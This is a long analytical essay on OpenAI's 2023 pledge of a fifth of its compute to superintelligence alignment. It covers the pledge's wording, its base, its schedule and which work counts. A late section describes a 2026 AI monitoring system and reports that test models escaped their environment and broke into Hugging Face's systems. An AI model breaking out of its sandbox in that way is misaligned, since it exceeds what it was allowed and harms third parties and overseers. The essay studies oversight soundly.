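Other critics made his original mistake. On the day Altman restated the pledge on X, a user proposed a correction through the site's fact-checking system, where users write and rate notes on posts. The note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), said that OpenAI had promised the compute "specifically to the superalignment effort co-led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike". In the announcement, the two men co-lead the team, and the compute goes to the effort. The user treated the team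 and the effort as the same thing, but was right that Altman had replaced superintelligence alignment with safety in general.

### How far the literal reading holds

Leike supported much of the literal reading in the summer of 2023, before there was any dispute. He told Filan that OpenAI was committing the compute "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence", restating the recipient mid-sentence. When Wiblin suggested that the new team might have about the most compute per person anywhere, Leike replied that this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He said his team might develop a method, and another team that was better at scaling things up might then use much of the compute on it.

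Leike had more to gain than almost anyone from saying the compute belonged to his team, so this is strong evidence of what the pledge was intended to mean. He also told both interviewers that the 20 percent applied to compute OpenAI already had or had ordered. The literal reading was therefore not invented as an excuse after the team collapsed.

The claim that OpenAI could provide all the compute at the end of the four years is weaker. People who read the pledge literally infer this from its lack of a schedule, but it does not fit what people on either side thought the pledge was for. Leike's team treated the pledge as an assurance that it would have the compute for its research, and it could not have planned around that assurance if OpenAI had been free to provide nothing for almost four years.

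Outsiders also assumed that the pledge would require OpenAI to give something up. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called it strong evidence that the company cared about alignment and was not just posturing. In a passage that Scene Wiki reproduces, he reasoned that this was "more resources than would be worth spending on a posture". Leike made a similar argument to Wiblin, saying that the commitment showed OpenAI was serious and that "nobody forced them to" make it. Both arguments depend on OpenAI having to give something up. If it could refuse every request, close the team and wait until 2027, it could have made the same announcement as a posture while giving up almost nothing.

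Lawyers call a promise "illusory" if the person making it remains free to do nothing, and courts generally prefer a reading that gives a promise some content. The pledge is not illusory, because even on the literal reading OpenAI has to deliver by 5 July 2027. But it is hard to believe that OpenAI meant to promise so little when it invited researchers to join, or that any of them understood it that way.

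A literal reader can fairly say that nobody has yet proved OpenAI broke the letter of the pledge, but that does not mean OpenAI is on course to keep it. Anyone who holds critics to "secured to date" and "over the next four years" must also hold OpenAI to "superintelligence alignment", and so cannot count the safety work on ChatGPT toward the 20 percent. When the four years end next July, this reading would be harder for OpenAI to meet than Kwon's.

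### Whether anyone could have measured the 20 percent

The main evidence for this view comes from one of Kahn's anonymous sources, who said there were never any clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The source also said OpenAI never told the team whether the compute would come at a steady rate or mostly in the fourth year. The source was describing what the team knew, so managers may have had a formula they did not share. But neither Kwon nor Altman mentioned one when they defended the pledge two months later.

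To calculate the share, OpenAI would also have had to choose whether to count chips or the work they can do. The two measures can give different shares if chips differ in quality. In the New Yorker passage that Zvi quotes, a researcher on the team said most of the team's compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Team members believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

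Suppose a company owns 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones, and each new chip does three times the work of an old one. If the safety researchers get 400 old chips, they have 20 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because the company's total capacity equals that of 4,000 old chips. "Compute" more naturally means computing power than the number of chips, but Leike and Sutskever did not explain in the announcement how to count chips of unequal power.

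The voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI and six other companies made to the White House in the same month as the pledge had a similar problem. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the text gave no "decidable criteria" for judging whether a company had done enough. So they divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and used these to score the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76 percent. Ambiguous wording was a main cause of their disagreements, and some commitments were so vague that the researchers questioned whether they meant anything.

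Their results also show that people can test a vague commitment. The two scorers agreed about three times in four, and the full group settled the other cases by discussion. OpenAI got the highest score, 25 out of 30. One of the five points it missed was for the commitment to empower trust and safety teams, which required public evidence that the company had given such a team adequate resources or authority. The compute pledge is easier to test than that commitment because it specifies a percentage, a starting date and a period of four years.

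A promise can be vague and still rule some things out. A friend who promises to arrive around eight and turns up at midnight has broken the promise, even though "around eight" has no exact limit. All of Kahn's sources, including the one who complained about the missing metrics, said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, so that source evidently thought the comparison was possible without them. If the team's share was at most 2 percent, as Farrow and Marantz's sources estimated, measuring compute in a different unit would have to raise it at least tenfold to reach the promised figure. The lack of a schedule is a much better defense for OpenAI, since a small share early on is compatible with a large one later.

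OpenAI cannot argue that the wording was too loose to be broken without giving up its own defense. Kwon told the senators that the company was continuing to uphold the commitment, NDTV reported. He had no basis for that claim if nobody can calculate the 20 percent.

OpenAI was also the only party that could have supplied the missing method, so the unclear terms don't release it from the pledge. A borrower who refuses to discuss how much he owes or when he will pay still owes the money. For the same reason, Stein-Perlman counted the lack of a plan as part of what OpenAI had done wrong.

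### Responsibility for a confusion left uncorrected

Stein-Perlman also complained that most people could not distinguish 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 from 20 percent of all its compute. He argued that a company is "kinda culpable" if its announcement confuses most readers and it does not correct them.

This would be too harsh if applied to every misreading. No company can correct every headline, and a clear answer doesn't always help. One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether the promised share might look small as OpenAI bought more compute, and Leike explained what the 20 percent covered. Wiblin still left out the limit when he introduced that episode.

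OpenAI's reply to the five senators is harder to excuse. Their question had also left out the limit, so the company knew they had the larger promise in mind. Kwon could have corrected them by saying that the pledge covered only compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and ran until July 2027. Instead he conveyed the limit only through the words "we had secured", which most people would miss unless they already knew about it.

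Stein-Perlman called Kwon's sentence close to the most misleading way of making the point. That is a little unfair, because Kwon did state the limit, which Altman left out the next day. But Stein-Perlman was right about the effect, since NDTV's report on the letter repeated the senators' mistake.

None of this proves that OpenAI planned the confusion. The larger figure won it praise in 2023, but by 2024 it was also causing trouble, since people who expected a fifth of all OpenAI's compute had more reason to feel cheated. Still, a company that innocently writes an unclear sentence can become responsible for it once it learns that people are relying on the wrong meaning and that it could easily correct them. OpenAI had reached that point by the time it answered the senators. Courts that read an unclear term against its drafter do so for a similar reason, because the drafter was best placed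 to prevent the problem.

### The case for leaving the details open

A defender of OpenAI can reply that the company was vague because it did not know how much compute the research would require. Leike told Filan in July 2023 that "we don't really know", and that the work might need much less than the 20 percent, or enough beyond it that he would have to ask for more. He did not want to squander the compute, and he said the team still had a lot to learn about using it wisely. He told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was really ready to run at scale. If OpenAI had set a yearly quota that summer, GPUs might have sat idle, or a team of about 20 people might have run large experiments just to use up its allowance.

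This is a good reason not to fix a timetable, but it matters who gets to use the flexibility. Leike expected the pace to depend on the research. He told Wiblin he was confident that if the team had a good plan for using more compute, it could make a strong case for getting it, even beyond the 20 percent. Kahn's sources said managers decided each quarter how much the team would get and routinely refused its requests for more. Uncertainty about future needs cannot justify such refusals, because researchers who ask for GPUs for a particular project already know what they need them for.

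Uncertainty also doesn't explain why OpenAI never published a method. It could have left the yearly amounts open and still said which work counted, who would decide, and how much of the total it had used so far. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had fulfilled them, and suggest that companies report on their progress after six months. OpenAI could have done both without knowing how the research would turn out, and it could have reported its progress as a percentage to avoid revealing how many chips it owned.

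## Which computing power the 20 percent was measured against

OpenAI promised 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" but did not define "secured" in its announcement. The word may have meant only the chips OpenAI was already using in July 2023, or also those it had on order. Many people later assumed the pledge covered all the compute OpenAI would ever have. The difference matters because the capacity OpenAI was running grew more than ninefold from 2023 to 2025.

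### Leike's definition

Leike explained the phrase in both of the long interviews he gave that summer. He told Filan that it meant "everything we have access to right now" plus everything OpenAI had placed purchase orders for. Filan had asked whether the company would keep the share at roughly 20 percent as it acquired more compute, and Leike answered that "it depends how things go". He said that if the research needed more than the promised amount, his team would have to "go back and ask for more", and he was optimistic about getting it.

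One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities (making its models more powerful) much faster than its investment in alignment. Wiblin added that the promised compute might end up small beside OpenAI's future total. Leike repeated his definition, which included purchase orders. He said people should compare the pledge with what OpenAI had previously invested in alignment, and that the increase was "not just like a 3x, but a lot more than that".

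This did not answer the listener's question about capabilities, but it suggests Leike thought of the pledge as a fixed amount of compute, big enough for serious research, whatever share of the company's total it later became.

Leike's answers are strong evidence that OpenAI did not promise a fifth of its future compute. If it had, he would have been entitled to more GPUs whenever the company acquired them, and would not have needed to ask. He also had nothing to gain from making the pledge sound smaller than it was.

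Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) noted this limit at the time, writing in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that 20 percent of the compute secured to date "is different from 20% of forward looking compute", because OpenAI's compute would inevitably grow. He still thought the amount far exceeded what anyone had expected. Kahn's sources applied the same limit when they said OpenAI had failed to deliver.

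When it made the pledge in July 2023, OpenAI had almost certainly not ordered all the compute it expected to use until 2027. If it had, the limit could have made little difference, because a fifth of its secured compute would have been a fifth of everything it planned to have. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company had relied on a single compute provider three years earlier and now used several. One of the newer suppliers, CoreWeave, has disclosed contracts with OpenAI worth $22 billion, signed in 2025, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power AI companies use. OpenAI cannot have counted those contracts in July 2023.

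The evidence therefore favors Leike's definition, which counts the compute OpenAI could use in July 2023 plus the compute it had on order. But he gave that definition in one sentence of a conversation, and it does not specify how large the total was.

### What counted as an order

Leike's phrase "purchase orders" is odd for a company that rents its chips. Epoch AI found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute in 2024 and used Microsoft's data centers. If the same was true in 2023, Microsoft would have ordered most of the chips, and OpenAI would have reserved time on them. Read literally, "purchase orders" would then have added almost nothing to the compute that the 20 percent was measured against.

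He more likely used it loosely, for capacity OpenAI had arranged to receive later. He told Filan that the total was "actually really a lot" because it included both the compute in use and the orders, which would be a strange reason to give if OpenAI had ordered very little.

Even so, some of Microsoft's promises might not count. A contract for a cluster of a certain size by a certain date is much like a purchase order, but nobody can work out 20 percent of a general promise to build more data centers as OpenAI grows. Many contracts probably fall between the two. Friar writes that OpenAI must commit years in advance to secure compute, but also that it commits money in stages as demand appears and keeps its contracts flexible. If its agreement with Microsoft worked that way in 2023, someone had to decide whether to count the stages OpenAI had not yet confirmed.

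### Whether the base included compute for customers

OpenAI might have promised a fifth of only its research compute, excluding the chips it used to serve ChatGPT users and other customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on running models for customers, so customers accounted for roughly a quarter of the total. If the split was similar in 2023, a fifth of research compute would have been about 15 percent of OpenAI's total compute.

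Leike said "everything", so he probably included the chips that ran the company's main product. But his definition probably did not cover the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products, because OpenAI did not pay for them and probably could not have reassigned them to research. Epoch AI's high estimate is that these chips together may amount to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

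### Chips or chip-hours

The base for the 20 percent could be a number of chips or an amount of work done by chips, usually measured in chip-hours. A share of the chips would be available to the superalignment team for the full four years, whereas a fixed number of chip-hours could run out sooner.

The source who complained to Kahn about the missing metrics mentioned two possible readings, "20% each year for four years" and "5% a year for four years". The first total is four times the second. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023, and call one unit running for one year a unit-year. If OpenAI promised a fifth of that capacity for all four years, it owed 20 units for four years, or 80 unit-years. If it promised a fifth of the work that capacity could do in one year, it owed 20 unit-years, which would give researchers 5 units at a time if spread evenly over the four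 years.

Chips still on order lower the total, because they can't do any work until they arrive. If half of the 100 units arrived a year after the announcement, the base could supply 350 unit-years by July 2027 instead of 400, and a fifth of 350 is 70.

Leike's definition sounds more like a count of capacity, because a company has "access to" chips and orders them. His concern that a much larger share would interfere with training new models also makes more sense if OpenAI was giving up a fifth of its chips rather than a twentieth.

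Farrow and Marantz's figure of more than a billion dollars offers another rough check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 was equivalent to 103,000 H100s, an Nvidia GPU that researchers often use to compare computing capacity. Renting a fifth of that for four years, at a typical price of about $2 per chip-hour, would cost roughly $1.4 billion. Renting 5 percent for the same period would cost about $360 million. The larger reading fits the magazine's figure better, although the smaller one could also reach a billion dollars if OpenAI had enough chips on order.

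### How the promised amount shrank as a share

In the earlier example, OpenAI promised 20 of its 100 units. If the company later has 300 units, the same 20 are 6.7 percent of the total. If it has 950, they are 2.1 percent, so the researchers' share has fallen by almost nine-tenths even though they have as much computing power as before.

OpenAI did grow at that pace. Friar gave its capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. AI companies often describe the size of their data centers by electrical power, measured in gigawatts. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, which is 6.7 percent of the 2024 figure and 2.1 percent of the 2025 figure.

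These percentages are approximate because Friar's figures appear to be rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. The true 2023 figure could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 gigawatts, and that range alone would put the promised amount between 1.6 and 2.6 percent of the 2025 total.

Epoch AI also reads the figures as year-end capacity, which for 2023 means nearly six months after the pledge. If OpenAI was already tripling its capacity every year, it had only about 0.12 gigawatts running when it announced the pledge. But it had probably already ordered most of the capacity it would add by the end of the year, because chips take time to deliver and install. The year-end figure may therefore be closer to Leike's base than the July figure would be, though it is likely to be too low because it leaves out any orders due in 2024 or later.

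Those orders could have made a big difference to the size of the pledge. In January 2025 OpenAI set a goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, and OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April 2026 that it had already passed that mark. A few months earlier, it had been running about 1.9 gigawatts. As OpenAI now uses the word, its "secured" compute was therefore more than five times what it had been running. OpenAI was much smaller in 2023, and there is no reason to think the ratio was that high then. If it had been five to one, a fifth of its secured compute would have equaled everything it was running at the end of that year.

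The table shows how much the size of the pledge depends on the base. The third row is only an illustration, calculated as if OpenAI had already ordered by July 2023 all the computing power it would be running at the end of 2024.

| Possible base | Size in gigawatts | A fifth of it | As a share of end-2024 capacity | As a share of end-2025 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in July 2023 (estimate) | 0.12 | 0.024 | 4.0% | 1.3% |
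| Running at the end of 2023 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| Running in July 2023, plus orders through 2024 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 20% | 6.3% |
| All compute, whenever acquired | grows every year | grows every year | 20% | 20% |

Gigawatts also understate the growth in OpenAI's computing power, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, compared with 9.5-fold in gigawatts. A fifth of the 2023 figure is the equivalent of 20,600 H100s, which is 5.3 percent of the 2024 total and 1.2 percent of 2025's.

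Epoch AI had to infer which chips OpenAI was using from Nvidia's sales, so it checked its estimates against reports of OpenAI's cloud computing spending. The spending-based estimate was similar for 2025 (1.64 million) but higher for 2024 (506,000), which would lower the 2024 share to about 4 percent.

### Converting a share of today's compute

Because of this growth, nobody can judge the pledge by setting a team's current share of OpenAI's compute beside the number 20. The share that would match the promise at any given time is:

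matching share = 20% × base ÷ OpenAI's total compute at that time

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it pledged 20 percent, so it owed alignment researchers 20 units. A journalist later learns that they are getting 2 percent of the company's compute. If OpenAI still had 100 units, they would be getting 2, a tenth of what it promised. If it had grown to 950 units, they would be getting 19, almost the full amount. To tell whether OpenAI had fallen far short or nearly kept its promise, the journalist would need to know how much compute it had when the share was measured.

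Converting the pledge into a share of later capacity helps OpenAI's case only a little, because the company dissolved the Superalignment team before most of the 2024 growth. If capacity rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts during that year, it had reached about 0.3 gigawatts by mid-May. Twenty percent of the capacity at the end of 2023 would then have been about 13 percent of the total, still far above the one to two percent that people close to the team later reported. Counting more of the chips on order in the base would raise that share and widen the gap.

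The conversion will matter much more when the four years end. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple during 2026, partly because Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year. If so, the 20,600 H100s will be less than 0.4 percent of its total by the end of the year. In July 2027, OpenAI could supply a fifth of what it was running at the end of 2023 by giving superintelligence alignment less than half a percent of its compute.

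## Whether the compute was for one team, one problem or all safety work

Next July, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute will be a small part of what the company runs. OpenAI can reach that amount easily if everything its staff call safety work counts, but it will be harder if only research on superintelligence alignment counts. If OpenAI owed the compute to the Superalignment team, it can't reach the amount at all, because it closed the team in May 2024. OpenAI's and Leike's statements in 2023, before anyone had a reason to argue about the pledge, mostly support the view that the compute was for aligning superintelligence, whichever team worked on it.

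### The case for the team

In the announcement, Leike and Sutskever introduced the team and pledged the compute "to this effort" in the same sentence, which suggests the compute was for the team. But the sentence begins "To solve this problem within four years", so "this effort" could equally mean the attempt to solve the problem.

OpenAI came closer to promising the compute to the team in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, which described its safety policies for the governments attending the UK's AI Safety Summit. In that document, dated 26 October, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it was pursuing its four-year goal by "investing in a new team called Superalignment". After naming the team's two leaders and describing the automated researcher they hoped to build, it said it planned to dedicate the 20 percent "to this effort". In the next sentence it promised that "the team" would share its results.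 It left out the July statement that many teams would contribute, so an official who read only this document would have had little reason to think anyone else would use the compute.

Even there, OpenAI did not explicitly say that the team would get the compute. Just before the pledge, it mentioned using a large amount of compute "to scale our efforts to align superintelligence", so "this effort" could again mean the research.

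The longer statement of the pledge in July is clearer. In it, Leike and Sutskever pledged the compute to a problem and said they expected many teams to contribute. Two weeks later, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team", so the other teams would not have been limited to their own budgets. Stein-Perlman withdrew the claim that OpenAI had promised the compute to the team after rereading the same passage.

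### How other teams would have used the compute

Leike thought his team might develop a method and another team might then spend much of the compute applying it at full scale. Suppose the Superalignment team uses one unit of compute to train a small model that finds bugs in another model's code and to show that it helps human raters. The team that trains OpenAI's main product then uses nine units to build a much larger bug finder and run it throughout training. OpenAI has spent ten units on the problem, but only one appears in the Superalignment team's budget. A former member who knew only that budget would honestly report a tenth of the true figure.

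Leike's other examples also needed far more compute at full scale. One was automated interpretability, in which an AI model explains what the parts of another model do. Leike told Filan that OpenAI could run its early version on every neuron in GPT-2, a small, old model, although most of the explanations were not very good. Running a better version on the company's biggest model would take much more compute. The automated alignment researcher would take even more, because Leike wanted to run the equivalent of millions of human employees.

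But Leike also seems to have expected his team to have a large say in how OpenAI used the compute, and to know where it went, even when other people ran the jobs. In his launch thread, which *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* reproduces, he invited researchers to "join us in researching how to best spend this compute". He told Filan that "we want to spend it wisely", and that "we" would have to ask for more if it ran out.

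OpenAI did not promise the team this control in the announcement, so the point depends on how Leike described his job. Still, it weakens Kwon's defense that the pledge was not just for one team. If other groups were using large amounts of the promised compute on superintelligence alignment before May 2024, Leike should have known, and he would have had less reason to complain publicly that his research was short of compute.

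### Why safety work on existing products did not count

Near the end of the announcement, Leike and Sutskever wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models. They also listed other risks that OpenAI was already studying, including misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, discrimination and addiction. The announcement that contained the pledge therefore described OpenAI's ordinary safety work as separate from the new team's work.

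This sentence describes the team's work and does not mention compute, so a defender of OpenAI could argue that the team's research added to existing safety work but that both could draw on the 20 percent. That would be a fair reply if the sentence were the only evidence. But Leike and Sutskever had already said that the compute was for aligning superintelligence, which is a different task from stopping a 2023 chatbot from repeating disinformation.

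Counting existing work would also have meant that the pledge added little. A company that already used 15 percent of its compute on product safety could have announced 20 percent and added only 5. Leike told Wiblin that the pledge was much more than a threefold increase over OpenAI's previous investment in alignment. That makes sense if he was comparing it with the small amount that had gone into long-term alignment research. If he was including all product safety work, OpenAI must have been using less than 7 percent of the same compute for alignment and product safety together.

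Leike explained the boundary most fully when he told Filan how the old alignment team had split. "Practical alignment", which had focused on GPT-4, moved to other teams after ChatGPT became a big product and needed more work than the alignment team was suited to do. "Scalable alignment" became the Superalignment team.

Given this history, Kwon changed the pledge substantially by describing it as a commitment to AI safety across the company. If that includes the practical alignment work Leike described, the same 20 percent would cover both a research team of about 20 people and a project with perhaps a hundred or more people, a profitable product and an existing claim on GPUs. OpenAI could then have met the pledge without giving the research team any compute.

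Later in the interview, Filan asked what other groups could do to complement the Superalignment team's research. Leike suggested making today's models more aligned, reducing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), preventing jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules) and monitoring for misuse. He thought all of this was important, and told Wiblin he wanted more people to join OpenAI's work on jailbreaks and abuse. But he said that work happened "in the context of the ChatGPT product", and contrasted it with his own team's aims.

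By December 2023, OpenAI had similarly divided its safety staff into three teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Safety Systems handled the risks of current products, Preparedness tested the most advanced models for catastrophic risks, and Superalignment studied future systems more capable than people. In a talk titled *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, the head of the Preparedness team described safety as a spectrum from bad people misusing AI, where he placed Safety Systems, to "bad AIs doing bad things to people", where he placed Superalignment.

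The idea of a spectrum helps OpenAI a little, because it implies that there are no sharp boundaries between the teams' subjects. But in its statement for the UK summit, OpenAI described all three teams and mentioned the 20 percent only when discussing Superalignment. It introduced Preparedness afterward as a response to risks "beyond the challenge of aligning superintelligence". If OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, the statement was an obvious place to say so, since it was telling governments about all of that work.

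In a May 2024 safety update for the AI Seoul Summit, OpenAI came close to Kwon's argument when it wrote that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI". That was true, and Leike had said much the same to both interviewers. But the fact that many teams work on safety does not mean OpenAI promised the 20 percent to all of them.

Kwon was therefore right about who could use the compute, but wrong about its permitted uses. Based on the 2023 record, OpenAI can count a product team's GPUs if the team was using them to develop or scale up a method for supervising systems smarter than people, but not if it was using them only to make ChatGPT more polite.

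### How the definition changes the result

A hypothetical budget shows how much depends on which work counts toward the pledge. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, has promised 20 of them, and uses its compute as follows.

| Use of compute | Units | Total if this row and those above it count |
|---|---|---|
| Research on superintelligence alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Testing new models for dangerous abilities | 2 | 4 |
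| Monitoring users for abuse | 4 | 8 |
| Training the chatbot on human feedback | 14 | 22 |
| Everything else | 78 | not counted |

With the same allocation of GPUs, the company has delivered 2 percent if only the research counts, a tenth of what it promised. The figure rises to 8 percent if it adds testing and monitoring, and to 22 percent, more than it promised, if it also adds feedback training.

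Including feedback training makes the biggest difference in this example, but the case for including it is the weakest. Leike and Sutskever named reinforcement learning from human feedback in the announcement as a technique that "will not scale to superintelligence". They started the project to find something better, so it would be strange for OpenAI to count routine use of the technique as part of that project.

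OpenAI also had a commercial reason to pay for that training. Leike told Filan that RLHF had made models much more commercially valuable. In 2023, Zvi expected companies to do a lot of this kind of safety work "purely for self-interested profit maximizing reasons". This suggests counting toward the pledge only the compute that OpenAI would not have used anyway to improve and sell its current products.

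But that test would penalize successful research. RLHF began as alignment research, and companies adopted it widely because it worked. If the Superalignment team had invented an equally useful method, OpenAI would soon have had a commercial reason to use it in every product, and the compute would then have stopped counting toward the pledge. Leike and Sutskever clearly wanted to include some of that later work, since they expected other teams to help by scaling methods "up to deployment".

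The purpose of each job is a better test. Jailbreaks, for example, belong partly to both kinds of work. Leike told Filan that ChatGPT would refuse to help with a crime but might agree if the user asked it to play a role, and that nobody knew why its training to refuse did not carry over. An experiment to find out why could teach researchers about the behavior of much more capable models when nobody can check them, while blocking one popular trick before the next product release would not. Both jobs might use the same model and GPUs, but only the experiment is research on superintelligence alignment.

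Testing for dangerous abilities is also hard to classify. Leike called it "very related" to his team's plan to test its own methods on deliberately misaligned models. Testing whether a model can copy itself out of a company's computers would help with that plan, but testing whether it gives useful advice on making a biological weapon mostly concerns misuse by people.

Experts can also disagree about whether work on the next model helps anyone learn how to align a superintelligence. Leike said in 2023 that his team's methods should help align GPT-5, which did not exist yet, and that the results would show whether the team was making progress. Zvi replied that it would be "fatal" to measure progress that way, because a method that works on GPT-5 may fail on a system that can outwit the people supervising it. If Leike was right, OpenAI could count much of the compute it used to try the team's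 methods on GPT-5 toward the pledge, but on Zvi's view that compute might have produced a better chatbot and almost no progress on aligning a superintelligence.

OpenAI's current research makes it harder to say which work counts as safety research. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company's progress on alignment and monitoring had "generally been very intertwined with general AI progress", and gave RLHF as one example. He also distinguished between getting an AI system to pursue the goal people give it and getting it to hold good values even in unfamiliar situations. He said he usually meant the second when he talked about the long-term importance of alignment research, but that the two could be hard to separate.

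He wrote that OpenAI's priorities now include "building an automated AI researcher" and working with it on the alignment problem. This resembles the Superalignment team's 2023 plan, which called for an automated alignment researcher. An automated AI researcher can work on making models more powerful as well as safer. Zvi had raised this problem when OpenAI announced the team, arguing that a human-level alignment researcher would also be a human-level capabilities researcher. Leike accepted that there was a lot of overlap. He told Filan that such a system could also run experiments on making training more efficient, though he thought alignment would gain more from automation because far fewer people worked on it.

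If OpenAI counted all the compute it uses to build and run an automated researcher, it could claim an enormous investment in superintelligence alignment while using the researcher mostly to build stronger models. A fairer count would include the compute for the researcher's alignment experiments, plus a share of the compute used to build it. OpenAI would then need to record what the researcher worked on.

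### The monitoring system of 2026

The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026 is a real example of the same difficulty. The company built it after two events. In July, models it was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

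OpenAI said in its post of 18 August that the system uses small detectors to inspect a model's internal activity each time the model produces a token, a short piece of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards. If a serious violation seems likely, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

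OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of its Sol model use tools. For Astra, it also requires monitoring for every other use with tools. The Next Web reports that the monitoring takes compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. A spokesperson described the cost as internal research and said OpenAI would not pass it on to customers, according to the same report.

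This 20 percent is a share of the compute being monitored, while the pledge was for 20 percent of OpenAI's compute. If a company uses 10 percent of its compute for inference that it monitors, the monitoring takes another 2 percent. Even if it monitored all its other work, monitoring would take only a sixth of its total compute, or 20 units out of every 120. OpenAI did not say how much it monitors, so outsiders can work out only this upper limit.

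OpenAI did not mention the 2023 pledge in the post or claim that monitoring counts toward it, but the company could reasonably argue that it does. The new system uses AI to evaluate AI and automates the search for bad behavior, as Leike and Sutskever had planned in 2023. Its investigators also look for models that try to escape human control, which was the problem the Superalignment team worked on. One part of the system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and Pachocki called this OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work.

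The argument against counting this compute is that most of it goes to guarding current models while people train, test and use them, which is not research even if it sometimes teaches something useful. In its August post, OpenAI listed monitoring, alignment and security as three separate safeguards and discussed its alignment research under a separate heading.

The compute that OpenAI used to develop the detectors and test whether they can catch a deceptive model fits the 2023 wording well. The compute used to run them on every Astra session fits less well, although the phrase about scaling methods up to deployment gives some support for counting it. An honest account would list the two amounts separately and let readers decide whether to include the second.

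Which definition is used could determine whether OpenAI keeps the pledge. Epoch AI's estimates and forecast imply that a fifth of the compute OpenAI was running at the end of 2023 will be less than 0.4 percent of its total by the end of 2026. If monitoring takes 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, then monitoring inference that uses 2 percent of OpenAI's compute would take another 0.4 percent. As long as it did that much monitoring, OpenAI could match the promised amount of compute under Kwon's definition without running any experiments on how to align a superintelligence.

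## Whether the compute was due at once, evenly or late

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team 317 days into its four-year pledge. If OpenAI owed the team a fifth of its compute from the first day, and former members are right about how little the team received, it was already far behind. If it could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, it may have been on schedule.

### "Over the next four years"

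Leike and Sutskever gave a period for the compute only once, in the longer of their two sentences, where they wrote that OpenAI was dedicating to the problem a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The phrase "over the next four years" could mean the period in which OpenAI would provide the compute, or it could describe the compute itself, so that the pledge was 20 percent of whatever OpenAI had already arranged to use during those years.

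News reports at the time differed on what the four years applied to. The Reuters report in the South China Morning Post linked them to the compute, while The Decoder mentioned them only as the deadline for solving the problem.

"Over the next four years" more naturally goes with "dedicating", because "to date" already specifies when OpenAI secured the compute. That reading still allows many schedules, just as someone who plans to read ten novels over the summer can read eight of them in August. But "over" suggests that at least some of the compute would come before the end. Leike and Sutskever wanted to solve the research problem "within four years", which only sets a deadline, and they could have used "within" for the compute too. They also wrote "we are dedicating", which fits a company that has started better than one that will start in 2026, though this is only a hint, since people also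 use the present tense for plans, as in "we are moving in June".

### Three schedules on a base of 100 units

Kahn's source suggested a third possible schedule besides 20 percent each year and 5 percent each year, with one or two percent for three years and then "the bulk of the commitment in the fourth year". The table shows the compute in unit-years under all three schedules for a company that had 100 units in July 2023. The back-loaded schedule has two rows because its total could be 20 or 80.

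| Schedule | Due by the team's dissolution | Due in the fourth year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent each year | 17 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent each year | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 percent for three years, then the rest of 20 | 0.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1 percent for three years, then the rest of 80 | 0.9 | 77 | 80 |

The totals differ fourfold because the first schedule gives researchers a fifth of the chips for all four years, while the second gives them the equivalent of a fifth of the chips for one year.

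The way people talked about the compute in 2023 gives some support to the smaller total. Wiblin asked Leike what would happen "if you use up this 20%", and Leike did not object that a share of capacity never runs out. But researchers talk about "spending" compute no matter how they get it, and Leike's definition of the base fits the larger total better.

The smaller total could also have been due early. If OpenAI had given researchers a fifth of its capacity until they had received 20 unit-years, they would have had 20 units for one year and nothing afterward. About 17 unit-years would again have been due by the time the team closed. All these figures assume that the 100 units were running from the start. If half arrived a year later, 20 percent each year would have required only about 9 unit-years by May 2024.

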